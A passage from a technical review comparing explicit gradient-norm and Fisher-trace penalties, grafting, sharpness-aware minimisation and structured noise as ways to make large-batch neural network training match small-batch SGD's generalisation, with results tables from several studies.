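which is the average single-image value divided by M. The variance part of the gradient-norm penalty depends on group size in the same way. In this respect the Fisher penalty is closer to what large-batch training is missing, even though it uses the wrong labels.

Neither argument explains why the gradient-norm penalty did slightly better on CIFAR-10. In the workshop version of their paper, Novack and colleagues conclude that neither penalty is consistently better, and note that this differs somewhat from the clear advantage Jastrzębski and colleagues reported for the Fisher penalty.

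### Tuned strengths and the theory

In Smith and colleagues' theory, the penalty's strength is a quarter of the small-batch learning rate, which was 0.1 for ResNet-18 and 0.15 for VGG11.

| Network | Theory | Best λ for both penalties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| VGG11 | 0.0375 | 0.5 | 13 |

The ResNet-18 value is fairly close and was the same on all four datasets. These runs also suit the comparison well because small-batch and penalised training took the same number of steps at the same learning rate, so the penalty had as long to act in both. At λ = 0.01, the explicit penalty supplies only about 40% of the variance penalty that the theory assigns to small-batch SGD, yet it recovered 85% of the gap on CIFAR-10. Accuracy may depend only weakly on λ in this range, but Novack and colleagues don't report the ResNet-18 accuracies at other strengths that would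 be needed to check this.

On VGG11, the best penalty strength was 0.5, far above the prediction. The true optimum may be higher, since 0.5 was the largest value in a sweep that Novack and colleagues plotted. The learning rates may explain part of the mismatch, because the large-batch VGG11 run worked best at 0.01, a fifteenth of the small-batch rate.

The results on the two networks support the theory's account of what to penalise better than its prediction of how strongly to penalise it. A penalty that works best at thirteen times its predicted strength may be useful regularisation without reproducing what SGD does.

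### Larger micro-batches

If small micro-batches are essential, the benefit should fade as they grow towards the size of the whole batch. Barrett and Dherin, Smith and colleagues, and Geiping and colleagues had all expected it to fade. Novack and colleagues tested this by raising the micro-batch size from 128 to 2,560, which was half of the large batch and about as many images as one graphics processor could handle. They retuned the learning rate and λ.

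On CIFAR-100 the benefit disappeared. Accuracy was 64.23% with the gradient-norm penalty and 65.44% with the Fisher penalty, below the 66.45% of plain large-batch training. Much of the benefit remained on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 27.71% without a penalty to 31.96% with the gradient-norm penalty and 37.71% with the Fisher penalty.

The tuned strengths help explain the difference. The Fisher penalty and the variance part of the gradient-norm penalty are both inversely proportional to group size, so a group of 2,560 needs a λ twenty times as high as a group of 128 to have the same effect. That λ would be 0.2, which is higher than any of the four runs used. The last column gives λ divided by group size, relative to the original runs.

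| Dataset | Penalty | λ at 2,560 | Share of gap recovered | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Gradient norm | 0.0025 | −49% | 1/80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fisher trace | 0.01 | −22% | 1/20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Gradient norm | 0.1 | 36% | 1/2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Fisher trace | 0.1 | 84% | 1/2 |

The CIFAR-100 runs kept almost none of the original penalty, while the Tiny-ImageNet runs kept half. The Fisher penalty also did better than the gradient norm on both datasets, as one would expect if raising λ does harm only when the penalty also includes the full gradient. By Barrett and Dherin's saddle-point condition, for example, a full-gradient penalty of 0.01 can trap training only where the loss has a curvature below −50, whereas a penalty of 0.2 can trap it where the curvature is below −2.5.

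It is unclear why tuning on CIFAR-100 settled on such low strengths. Strong penalties may have made training unstable, or the search may not have included the right combinations. The penalised runs that scored below plain large-batch training suggest some problem of this kind. A penalised run with λ set to zero is the same as a plain one, so a thorough search should not have ended two points lower unless something besides the penalty had changed.

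That change could have been in batch normalisation. A program that splits a large batch into micro-batches normally computes the normalisation averages over each micro-batch, so larger micro-batches probably meant averages over 2,560 images instead of 128. Hoffer and colleagues' results suggest that this alone can lower accuracy.

The VGG11 network avoids this problem because it has no batch normalisation. With the gradient-norm penalty and large batches of 5,000, accuracy fell as the micro-batches grew:

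| Micro-batch size | Accuracy | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76.89% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 75.19% | 30% |
| 2,500 | 75.11% | 28% |

(The result at 100 is lower than the 77.62% in the main VGG11 comparison. Its confidence interval, ±0.72 points, is wide enough to cover most of the difference.)

This is the clearest evidence that group size matters for a gradient-norm penalty. With groups of 2,500, the penalty still recovered over a quarter of the gap. But the penalty's strength changed too. With groups of 1,000, the best λ was 0.25, half the value for groups of 100, so the variance part was a twentieth as strong. Larger groups worked less well at the best strengths Novack and colleagues found, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of group size from that of the variance penalty's strength.

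### Penalising one micro-batch per step

The averaged penalty requires second derivatives for all 40 micro-batches at every step. To save computation, Novack and colleagues also tried penalising the gradient norm of one micro-batch, while still computing the ordinary loss on the whole large batch. At fixed parameters, a randomly chosen micro-batch gives the same penalty on average as all 40, but with more variation.

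On CIFAR-100, the two versions reached similar final accuracy. Each step of the single-micro-batch version was faster, but the averaged version needed considerably fewer steps to reach its best accuracy. According to the appendix, all the Tiny-ImageNet penalties in the main comparison used the single-micro-batch version to save computing time. The largest gains in the study, which were on Tiny-ImageNet, therefore came from that version and not from the averaged penalty that the four-dataset comparison nominally tests.

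Novack and colleagues tried this version on VGG11 with groups of 50, 100, 1,000 and 2,500 images and strengths up to 0.5. Smaller groups and stronger penalties both raised accuracy. They report that the best setting came close to small-batch SGD and sometimes beat it, but the SGD run in that comparison used a learning rate of 0.01 instead of its tuned rate of 0.15. Small-batch SGD reached 78.19% at the tuned rate, while all the accuracies in their plot, including SGD's, are below 77%. So at least a point of the original VGG11 gap comes from the higher learning rate that small batches could use, and the single-micro-batch penalty did not close the whole gap.

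In small-batch training on CIFAR-10 with the Fisher penalty, Jastrzębski and colleagues reached 79.7% accuracy when they penalised the gradient of just one image per batch, and 80.02% when they penalised the average gradient of the batch. They searched for the strength of the single-image penalty in a range a hundred times lower. This fits the formula above, because a batch of 128 makes the Fisher penalty 128 times weaker at the same λ.

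### Small groups without small updates

As in Geiping and colleagues' recipe, the penalised runs make no separate update for each small group, but the groups remain inside the loss.

Once λ is adjusted, the Fisher penalty has the same average effect with groups of 1 as with groups of 128. This suggests that large-batch training may need a penalty on how much individual images' gradients disagree, and that small groups are only one convenient way to compute it. The gradient-norm penalty is more sensitive to group size because it combines the variance between images' gradients with the size of the full gradient, and the full gradient contributes a larger share as the groups grow.

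Research on sharpness-aware minimisation supports this. That method computes the gradient after a short uphill move and applies it at the original position. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* that earlier experiments found the method improves generalisation when each small group of examples determines its own uphill direction, with larger gains for smaller groups. The method brings little or no gain when the full training set determines the direction.

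Luo and colleagues derived the average path of a simplified version of the method. With an uphill move of ρ times the gradient and groups of m examples, training descends

$$L + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{\rho}{2m}\,\Gamma,$$

where Γ is the variance of the per-example gradients. If the full training set determines the uphill direction, the last term disappears. The full-gradient term stays, so the poor results of the full-set version suggest that this term contributes little to generalisation.

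The method also varies the group size without changing the noise in the update much, because the batch behind each update stays the same and only its division into groups changes. Luo and colleagues started training from a poor minimum that SGD struggles to leave at a low learning rate. With smaller groups, the gradient variance fell faster and training left the minimum sooner. This is evidence about sharpness-aware minimisation, not SGD, but it fits the VGG11 results, where the gain also shrank as the groups grew.

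Luo and colleagues add that near a minimum, the covariance of the gradients, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian are approximately equal, so penalising the trace of any one of them should have a similar effect. That could explain why the gradient-norm and Fisher penalties gave similar accuracies. The approximation works best when the predicted probabilities match how often each label occurs. It is less reliable for a network that has memorised its training set, because such a network classifies every training image correctly even when it gives some probability to other labels.

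Some randomness also remained in Novack and colleagues' runs. With batches of 5,120, the variance of the gradient noise was about a fortieth of that with batches of 128, and the Fisher penalty adds randomness because it draws a new label for every image. The penalty's success shows that large-batch training can match small-batch SGD with far less sampling noise, but it doesn't show that large-batch training can do so without any.

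### Gradient sizes during training

In Novack and colleagues' plain large-batch runs, the average gradient norm over groups of 128 images rose sharply early in training and then fell far below its value under small-batch SGD. Jastrzębski and colleagues had seen a similar early spike in the Fisher trace and called it *catastrophic Fisher explosion*.

Both the gradient-norm and the Fisher penalty prevented most of the early rise. Later in training, the gradients became much smaller than SGD's with the gradient-norm penalty, but stayed closer to SGD's with the Fisher penalty. Training progressed slightly faster per step with the gradient-norm penalty, but accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly, while training with the Fisher penalty was slower and steadier. The Jacobian penalties and the penalties on groups of 2,560 reproduced SGD's gradient sizes less well and mostly led to worse generalisation.

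Novack and colleagues regard this match as an important part of recovering SGD's accuracy. The correlation is suggestive, but penalising gradient length shortens gradients whether or not that is why accuracy improves. The later part of the curves is especially hard to interpret because small-batch SGD at a constant learning rate keeps moving around near a minimum, which probably prevents its gradients from vanishing, while large-batch training moves around much less.

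On CIFAR-10, some methods that changed only the length of each large-batch step came close to small-batch SGD's accuracy without matching its gradient sizes, so matching them is not necessary on that dataset.

### With momentum and weight decay

The main runs used plain SGD, so Novack and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 comparison with momentum, weight decay and a learning rate that falls gradually to zero over 300 epochs.

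| Training on CIFAR-100 | Plain SGD | With the added tools |
|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 71.01% | 72.59% |
| Large batches | 66.45% | 67.47% |
| Large batches + gradient norm | 70.22% (83%) | 70.58% (61%) |
| Large batches + Fisher trace | 71.19% (104%) | 72.53% (99%) |

The gap grew from 4.56 to 5.12 points, so the lack of these tools does not explain why large batches had done worse. The Fisher penalty again recovered nearly all of the gap, but the share recovered by the gradient-norm penalty fell from 83% to 61%.

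The schedule makes the small-batch baseline uncertain. Novack and colleagues state that all their experiments ran for 50,000 steps, except those with VGG11. If these runs did too, the small-batch network trained for only 128 epochs, and its learning rate would still have been about 60% of its starting value at the end. The large-batch network would have gone through the whole schedule about 17 times. A small-batch run that completed the schedule might have scored higher, in which case both penalties would have recovered less of the gap.

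## The same penalties added to small-batch training

Novack and colleagues compared penalised large-batch runs with small-batch runs that had no explicit penalty. A penalty that improves training at every batch size would do well in that comparison even if it did not replace small-batch regularisation. Suppose small batches reach 70% accuracy, large batches 65%, and large batches with a penalty 70%. By the usual measure, the penalty closes the gap. But if the same penalty raises the small-batch run to 75%, small batches are still five points ahead, and the large-batch run still lacks whatever gives them that advantage.

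Ruling this out requires small-batch runs with the penalty. Several studies have added gradient penalties to small-batch training, usually to raise accuracy. Some of the gains are as large as the differences in accuracy between batch sizes.

### The Fisher penalty at low and tuned learning rates

In their main experiments, Jastrzębski and colleagues kept the batch size at 128 and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of the best value they had found, or a thirtieth on Tiny-ImageNet. In Smith and colleagues' theory, a lower learning rate weakens the implicit penalty, as a larger batch does. The networks still fitted their training images almost perfectly, but test accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points.

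They then added the Fisher trace penalty, which uses labels sampled from the network's own predictions. They compared it with the ordinary gradient-norm penalty, a penalty that uses labels drawn uniformly at random, and Drucker and Le Cun's penalty on gradients with respect to the input images. The table gives test accuracy for three of their five settings.

| Training | Wide ResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | Small network, CIFAR-10 |
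|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate | 54.67% | 45.86% | 76.94% |
| Low learning rate | 52.57% | 36.86% | 71.32% |
| + Fisher trace | 56.73% | 49.87% | 79.66% |
| + Gradient norm | 56.44% | 47.35% | 75.73% |
| + Random labels | 55.41% | 48.26% | 79.76% |
| + Input gradient | 52.79% | 45.26% | 75.68% |

The Fisher penalty recovered between 145% and 198% of the accuracy lost by lowering the learning rate. Part of the excess over 100% may arise because researchers can tune the strength of an explicit penalty, whereas the strength of the implicit one depends on the learning rate. The explicit penalty may also have an effect that a higher learning rate does not.

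The evidence is clearer for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, where all four penalties beat the 53.96% accuracy reached with a tuned learning rate. The input-gradient penalty did best, at 58.68%, but the theory of small-batch SGD does not predict that penalty. Closing a performance gap is therefore weak evidence that a penalty matches SGD's implicit regularisation.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also added the Fisher penalty at the tuned learning rate, this time with data augmentation in every setting.

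| Network and data | Tuned rate | With Fisher penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 54.70% | 60.00% | 5.30 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 59.82% | 65.08% | 5.26 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 69.48% | 71.53% | 2.05 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 87.16% | 87.52% | 0.36 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.41% | 74.19% | −0.22 |

They expected small gains here, because a tuned learning rate should already supply the regularisation that the penalty imitates. The last two rows fit that expectation, but the five-point gains in the first two do not.

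The Tiny-ImageNet runs used augmentation at both learning rates, so their gains are directly comparable. The penalty added 4.16 points at the low rate and 5.30 at the tuned rate, which widened the accuracy gap between them from 2.1 points to 3.3. If the penalty had only replaced the effect of a high learning rate, the gap should have shrunk. But the penalised low-rate network reached only 81% accuracy on its training images, compared with about 94% at the tuned rate, so slow learning may have held it back.

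### Learning from wrong labels

Experiments with wrong labels suggest one reason the penalty could help at any batch size. Jastrzębski and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter or half of the CIFAR-100 training images and trained with small batches. With half the labels randomised, the Fisher penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 30.05% to 51.33%. A ResNet's accuracy rose less, from 43.35% to 47.99%.

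The penalty slowed learning from both correctly labelled and mislabelled images, but it had a greater effect on the mislabelled ones, which had larger gradients. With a quarter of the labels randomised, VGG-11's final accuracy on the correctly labelled training images fell from 99.79% to 79.52%.

Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the penalty strengthens SGD's existing tendency to learn clean examples first. This is compatible with SGD having an implicit penalty of the same kind. If it does, the implicit penalty was far too weak here, because adding an explicit one gained 21 points in a run that already used small batches.

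### Sharpness-aware minimisation as a gradient-norm penalty

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta),$$

where δ is a change to the parameters and ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the worst point in the neighbourhood exactly would take too long. SAM approximates it with a single move of length ρ in the uphill direction, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original position:

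$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right),\qquad g=\nabla L(\theta).$$

The connection with the penalty appears in work by Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*. They penalise the gradient's length instead of its squared length, so their objective is L + λ‖∇L‖. The gradient of this objective is g + λHg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian. Replacing the Hessian product with a finite difference over an uphill move of length r gives

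$$g+\frac{\lambda}{r}\left[\nabla L\!\left(\theta+r\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)-g\right]=(1-\alpha)\,g+\alpha\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta+r\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda}{r}.$$

The update reduces to ordinary training when α is 0 and to exactly SAM's update, with ρ = r, when α is 1, because the first term vanishes. SAM is therefore a finite-difference gradient-norm penalty whose strength λ equals the length of the uphill move.

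As with the squared penalty, the finite difference is exact on a parabola but not in a neural network, where SAM therefore only approximates the exact penalty.

Karakida and colleagues give the corresponding result for a squared penalty, (γ/2)‖∇L‖². When γ = ε, an uphill move of εg makes the update equal to the gradient at θ + εg. SAM's move has a fixed length ρ, so ε equals ρ/‖g‖, and the equivalent penalty strength γ grows as the gradient shrinks. SAM can therefore keep regularising late in training, when a squared penalty of constant strength has faded. SGD's implicit penalty also fades at a constant learning rate, so SAM does not simply strengthen it.

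Zhao and colleagues added their penalty to ordinary mini-batch training. They first chose settings that worked well without the penalty, then tuned the length of SAM's uphill move, and finally α. The table gives test *error*, so lower is better.

| Network and data | Standard | SAM | Penalty with tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.53% | 2.78% | 2.52% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.99% | 16.53% | 16.02% |
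| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 15.92% | 15.33% | 14.75% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.64% | 23.16% | 22.87% |

The best α was usually around 0.7 or 0.8. Zhao and colleagues seem to have chosen it by test error, which may account for part of the small advantage over SAM. The three-point improvement over standard training on CIFAR-100 is too large to explain this way, since the error varied by only about 0.2 points between runs.

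When the penalty strength α was well above 1, the gradient length fell quickly to almost zero and test error rose. Test error also varied among runs that ended with tiny gradients, so a small gradient does not guarantee good predictions.

Zhao and colleagues' results show that penalising gradients can improve networks that already train well with SGD, although they did not compare batch sizes. Geiping and colleagues found no significant gain from SAM in full-batch training. If those runs computed SAM's uphill direction from the full gradient, the result fits the evidence that SAM works best when that direction is computed from small groups of examples.

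### The length of the uphill move

The method used to compute the penalty can also add a benefit. Karakida and colleagues trained networks using SGD with a batch size of 128 and computed the penalty on each batch's gradient. They compared calculating the penalty exactly with approximating it with finite differences, using a step either uphill or downhill. The table gives each method's best test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

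| Network and data | Uphill | Downhill | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, augmented | 96.1% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 71.2% | 70.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100, augmented | 81.2% | 80.2% | 80.3% |

The finite-difference methods had an advantage in this comparison because Karakida and colleagues tuned both the penalty strength and the length of the move, whereas the exact method has only a strength to tune. But long uphill moves also beat the exact penalty on ResNet-18 when the researchers fixed the strength at one value for all methods. The best ResNet-18 settings were close to γ = ε, where the update is the same as SAM's.

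For a linear model with squared error, the curvature is the same everywhere, so all three methods give the same gradient. To compare them on a model where they differ, Karakida and colleagues analysed a *diagonal linear network*, a linear predictor in which each weight is the difference of two squared parameters. They proved that, under certain conditions, the penalty has the same effect on the final solution as starting from smaller parameters, which favours predictors that use few inputs. A moderately long uphill move strengthens this preference, and a downhill move can weaken it.

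In an experiment on artificial data with few relevant inputs, longer uphill moves lowered the test loss until they became so long that training diverged. The extra gain from a long move therefore comes from a somewhat different regulariser, not from restoring SGD's implicit penalty, which is the exact gradient-norm penalty in Smith and colleagues' derivation.

### Gradient variance as a measure of sensitivity

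Most of this work links small gradients to good predictions through flat minima. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) offer a different explanation in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They argue that the variance of the gradients across training examples indicates how much the trained parameters would change with different training examples. The *bootstrap* is a statistical method that estimates this kind of sensitivity by repeatedly resampling the existing data.

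Lan and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment replaces the network with a point on a plane and each example with a loss surface over that plane. The full population has 30 surfaces, each with a minimum at (7, 7) and either a second dip or a bump at one of eight other points. To build a training set, they drew 30 surfaces with replacement and averaged them. On average, a draw misses about 11 of the 30 surfaces and repeats some others. An unlucky draw can therefore include too many surfaces with a dip at the same point, which creates a spurious minimum there.

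In the illustrated training set, the spurious minimum at (7, 1) is deeper and wider than the one at (7, 7), and the gradients around it are smaller. A preference for flat minima or small full-batch gradients would therefore favour the spurious minimum, but SGD settled at (7, 7). The surfaces differ more from one another around (7, 1), so the batch gradients vary more there.

Averaged over 100 starting points, SGD's test loss was 5.33. Lan and colleagues also ran full-batch gradient descent, which had an average loss of 13.99 without noise and 11.09 with random noise that did not depend on the data. Adding this kind of noise was therefore not enough to match SGD.

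Every surface in this design has a minimum at (7, 7), so the gradient variance there is close to zero, which makes the right answer unusually easy to recognise. In a network that can fit every training example exactly, the variance is zero even at exact fits that predict badly, so it could guide training only before the network reaches an exact fit.

The experiment also does not show whether the implicit penalty steered SGD away from the spurious minimum or larger random fluctuations pushed it out, since both effects depend on the variance. Full-batch descent with an explicit variance penalty could separate the two effects, but Lan and colleagues added their penalties only to SGD.

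### From one replaced example to the test loss

The mathematical argument starts by replacing one training example with a new one and training again. The loss on the new example is usually lower when the model has trained on it than when it has not. Averaged over all possible replacements, this difference equals the expected gap between test loss and training loss.

Suppose the replacement changes the trained parameters by δ. If the network fits the new example so well that its gradient is almost zero, only the second-order term of a Taylor expansion matters:

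$$\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta^{\top}H\delta\right].$$

For a single parameter with curvature H = 4 and a typical change δ = 0.1, the gap is about 0.02. A flatter minimum reduces the gap by lowering H, and more stable training reduces it by lowering δ.

The change δ builds up over the steps that use the replaced example, each of which contributes an amount proportional to the difference between the old and new examples' gradients. Lan and colleagues bound the total by the accumulated variance of individual gradients across the population plus the accumulated squared difference between each batch's gradient and the population's average gradient. The population variance cannot be computed directly, so the variance across training examples serves as an estimate, as in the bootstrap. Smith and colleagues had found that small-batch SGD implicitly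 penalises the variance across training examples.

The argument requires the curvature to be far below 1 divided by the learning rate, but large networks often train near the stability limit of 2 divided by the learning rate. The proof also treats the gradient on a single example as small, although the stated assumption covers only the average gradient over the training set. The two conditions agree when the network fits every example exactly, but not in general.

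Lan and colleagues also assume that sampling with replacement produces the same implicit variance penalty as sampling without replacement. Beneventano's analysis contradicts this, because only the full-gradient penalty remains on the average path under sampling with replacement.

### Two variance penalties on top of SGD

Lan and colleagues turned the two terms of their bound into explicit penalties:

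$$R_1=\lambda_1\Gamma,\qquad R_2=\lambda_2\lVert\nabla L_B-\nabla L\rVert^2,$$

where Γ is the variance of the gradients across training examples, as before, and ∇L_B is the gradient of the current batch. They argue that SGD already handles the first term implicitly but not the second.

On average, R₂ pushes the parameters in the same direction as R₁. This is because, at fixed parameters, the average of ‖∇L_B − ∇L‖² over random batches is Γ divided by the batch size, apart from a factor close to 1 for large training sets.

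They first added both penalties to SGD on a diagonal linear network with 40 training examples and 100 inputs, only five of which mattered. Most penalised runs had a lower test loss than plain SGD from the same starting point. With λ₂ set to twice λ₁, the best test loss was 14% lower than with R₁ alone. The argument about averages doesn't obviously explain this extra gain, which may depend on the noise in R₂ or on the range of strengths they tried.

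They also trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST with batches of 32. To save computation, they used only R₂ and dropped from it the full gradient ∇L, which soon became much smaller than most batch gradients. This left λ₂‖∇L_B‖², the gradient-norm penalty that Smith and colleagues derived, so the experiment strengthened SGD's supposed implicit penalty.

Weak penalties consistently lowered the average test loss below that of SGD with tuned weight decay. Stronger penalties helped more at low learning rates but could do harm at high ones. This pattern would make sense if the explicit and implicit penalties add up, because a higher learning rate already strengthens the implicit one. The harm might also come from unstable training when a strong penalty is combined with large steps.

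### Gains at small and large batch sizes

If the explicit penalty replaces the implicit regularisation of small batches, it should help large-batch training much more than well-tuned small-batch training. Similar gains at both sizes would suggest that the penalty is a generally useful regulariser, and the gap between large- and small-batch training would remain. Even if the penalty is a replacement, small-batch training could gain somewhat from it, because the learning rate that works best overall may make the implicit penalty too weak. In that case, tuning the explicit penalty separately for each batch size should still close the gap.

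Geiping and colleagues' results come closest to the replacement pattern, with the penalty adding 0.85 points in full-batch training at an unchanged learning rate but only 0.11 points in SGD. Jastrzębski and colleagues' results for their small network are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the Fisher penalty closed over 150% of the 3.35-point gap between large-batch training and unpenalised small-batch training. But small-batch training with the penalty reached 79.66%, about one point above the 78.7% for penalised large batches, so by this measure the penalty closed only 71% of the original gap. That figure may still be too high, because the penalised small-batch run used a tenth of the tuned learning rate and might have done better at the full rate.

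Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. Dash, Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients*, combined gradient regularisation with natural-gradient training, which uses the Fisher matrix to rescale each step. They report better generalisation than SGD, AdamW and second-order methods without the regularisation, which suggests that gradient regularisation is useful beyond SGD. *Nexus* (2026) includes a batch-size comparison, but its regulariser encourages a form of geometric closeness rather than penalising the gradient norm. In language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, halving the batch size to 128 produced a favourable bias early in training but raised the final loss by more than 0.02.

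Novack and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet results, where the Fisher penalty recovered 105% of an 11.93-point gap, most need a small-batch control. Jastrzębski and colleagues gained 5.30 points on that dataset by adding the same kind of penalty to tuned small-batch training. If Novack and colleagues' small-batch network had gained as much, it would have reached about 44.9%, compared with 40.25% for penalised large batches, and the penalty would have closed about 61% of the gap. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different networks and training recipes.

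## Large-batch training improved by step length or injected noise

Large-batch training can be improved without a gradient penalty. Novack and colleagues also tried changing only the length of each large-batch step. On CIFAR-10, this recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that a ResNet-18 lost with large batches, more than either of their successful penalties recovered. On CIFAR-100, it recovered less than half. Other researchers have added artificial noise to large-batch training, which can close the accuracy gap with small-batch training or lower accuracy further, depending on the form of the noise.

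### Small-batch step lengths

Each training step has a direction and a length. *Grafting* takes the direction from one method and the length from another:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lVert s\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

where g is the step that supplies the direction and s is the step that supplies the length.

Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates*, introduced grafting, a way to compare optimisers by combining one's step directions with another's step lengths. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with SGD and with AdaGrad, which shortens a parameter's steps as its past gradients accumulate. SGD reached 75.4% accuracy and AdaGrad 65.3%. AdaGrad's directions with SGD's step lengths gave 73.7%, while the reverse combination gave 65.0%. Most of the difference therefore came from step length.

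Novack and colleagues applied the idea to batch size. The gradient of a batch of 5,120 images always supplied the direction, and they set the length in three ways:

- *Iterative grafting* picks one of the large batch's 40 micro-batches at random and uses the length of its gradient, multiplied by the learning rate.
- *External grafting* uses the step lengths from a separate small-batch run.
- *Normalised gradient descent* gives every step the same length.

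Small-batch gradients are longer because their average squared length includes a larger variance term, Γ/B, on top of ‖∇L‖². Suppose the full gradient has length 1 and the variance term is 3 for groups of 128 images. A typical group's gradient then has length 2, and the gradient of 5,120 images has length 1.04. If the full gradient later shrinks to 0.1 and the groups' variance term to 1, these lengths become 1.0 and 0.19. The small-batch step is about twice as long at first and five times as long later, so multiplying the large-batch learning rate by a constant cannot reproduce the small-batch step lengths.

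The table gives test accuracy, with the share of the gap recovered in brackets.

| Network and data | Small batches | Large batches | External grafting | Iterative grafting | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.33% | 89.99% | 92.12% (91%) | 92.16% (93%) | 92.10% (90%) |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 89.56% | 86.97% | 88.65% (65%) | 89.06% (81%) | 89.39% (93%) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 71.21% | 66.17% | 68.3% (42%) | 68.4% (44%) | 66.83% (13%) |
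| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 64.26% | 55.94% | 59.71% (45%) | 63.48% (91%) | 58.05% (25%) |

Normalised gradient descent did surprisingly well on CIFAR-10, given that it uses no information about small groups of images. It resembles the clipping that closed about a third of the gap in Geiping and colleagues' experiments, because when the gradient exceeds the clipping limit, the step length depends only on the learning rate.

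*Tula* (2026) describes a method for training across many machines. It rescales large-batch gradients to approximate the regularising effect of small batches. Multiplying the gradients by a fixed factor improved accuracy over plain large-batch training, but too large a factor made convergence worse.

### The reversal on CIFAR-100

Novack and colleagues report that neither grafting nor normalised gradient descent matched small-batch accuracy on CIFAR-100, however they were tuned. If they had tested only CIFAR-10, they would probably have concluded that step length explains most of the gap. They criticise the field for relying on CIFAR-10 alone, citing papers by Geiping and colleagues and by Barrett and Dherin, among others.

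The reversal is clearer for ResNet-18 than for VGG16. With VGG16 on CIFAR-100, iterative grafting closed 91% of the gap, a larger share than the gradient-norm penalty closed with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. External grafting closed only 45%, possibly because its step lengths don't respond to the current parameters.

The gain on ResNet-18 may be small partly because the baseline was stronger. The plain large-batch run used a learning rate of 0.5 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.1 on CIFAR-10, so it already took longer steps. But this does not explain why the grafted runs finished at least 2.8 points below small-batch SGD.

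The grafted ResNet-18 runs are also the evidence that large-batch training can nearly close the gap on CIFAR-10 without matching SGD's gradient sizes. On CIFAR-100, the mismatch in the middle of training was much larger and accuracy was worse. Matching could still be necessary there, or the mismatch and the worse accuracy could have a common cause. Iterative grafting nearly succeeded with VGG16, which might have helped settle this, but Novack and colleagues plotted the gradient sizes only for ResNet-18.

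### Noise with the structure of SGD's

If large batches do worse because their gradients have too little noise, adding noise should help. Geiping and colleagues tried two simple forms of noise in full-batch training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 75.42% without added noise, 61.41% with additive noise and 79.25% with multiplicative noise, all far below SGD's 95.70%. This was a hard test for added noise, because the run without it lasted only 300 steps.

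Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, had more success with noise made from the gradients of individual examples. They start by writing an SGD step as a weighted sum of all n per-example gradients. With a batch of b examples, SGD gives each example in the batch a weight of 1/b and all the others a weight of zero. Wu and colleagues replaced these weights with other random numbers that have the same average and nearly the same variance, such as

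$$w_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{\varepsilon_i}{\sqrt{bn}},$$

where each εᵢ is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. The program multiplies each example's loss by its weight, adds up the results and computes one gradient.

With 50,000 examples and b = 100, the random part of each weight is typically about 22 times its average. Unlike the weights in an ordinary batch, almost half of these weights are negative, so each step pushes towards a higher loss on almost half of the examples. Wu and colleagues still found that full-batch training with this noise generalised about as well as SGD on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10. Noise from other distributions also worked if its size and covariance were suitable.

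They also proved that, for linear regression, the same upper bound on test error applies to small-batch SGD and to large-batch training with suitable noise. The two errors could still differ, but the result shows why the exact distribution of the noise might not matter. In a linear model with squared error, the noise adds up linearly, so the expected error depends only on the noise's mean and covariance.

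The covariance of the noise does seem to matter. In an earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite, training with noise that was independent for each *parameter* did much worse than SGD. Weighting each *example* independently still produces noise made of real gradients. Unlike noise of a fixed size in every parameter, this noise disappears when the network fits every example exactly. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) also links SGD's flatter solutions to the directions of its noise, and finds that generic noise does not readily reproduce those solutions.

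In a further test, Wu and colleagues added structured noise to large-batch training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

| Batch size | Plain SGD | With structured noise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.38% | – |
| 2,000 | 72.78% | 76.83% |
| 5,000 | 59.16% | 76.46% |

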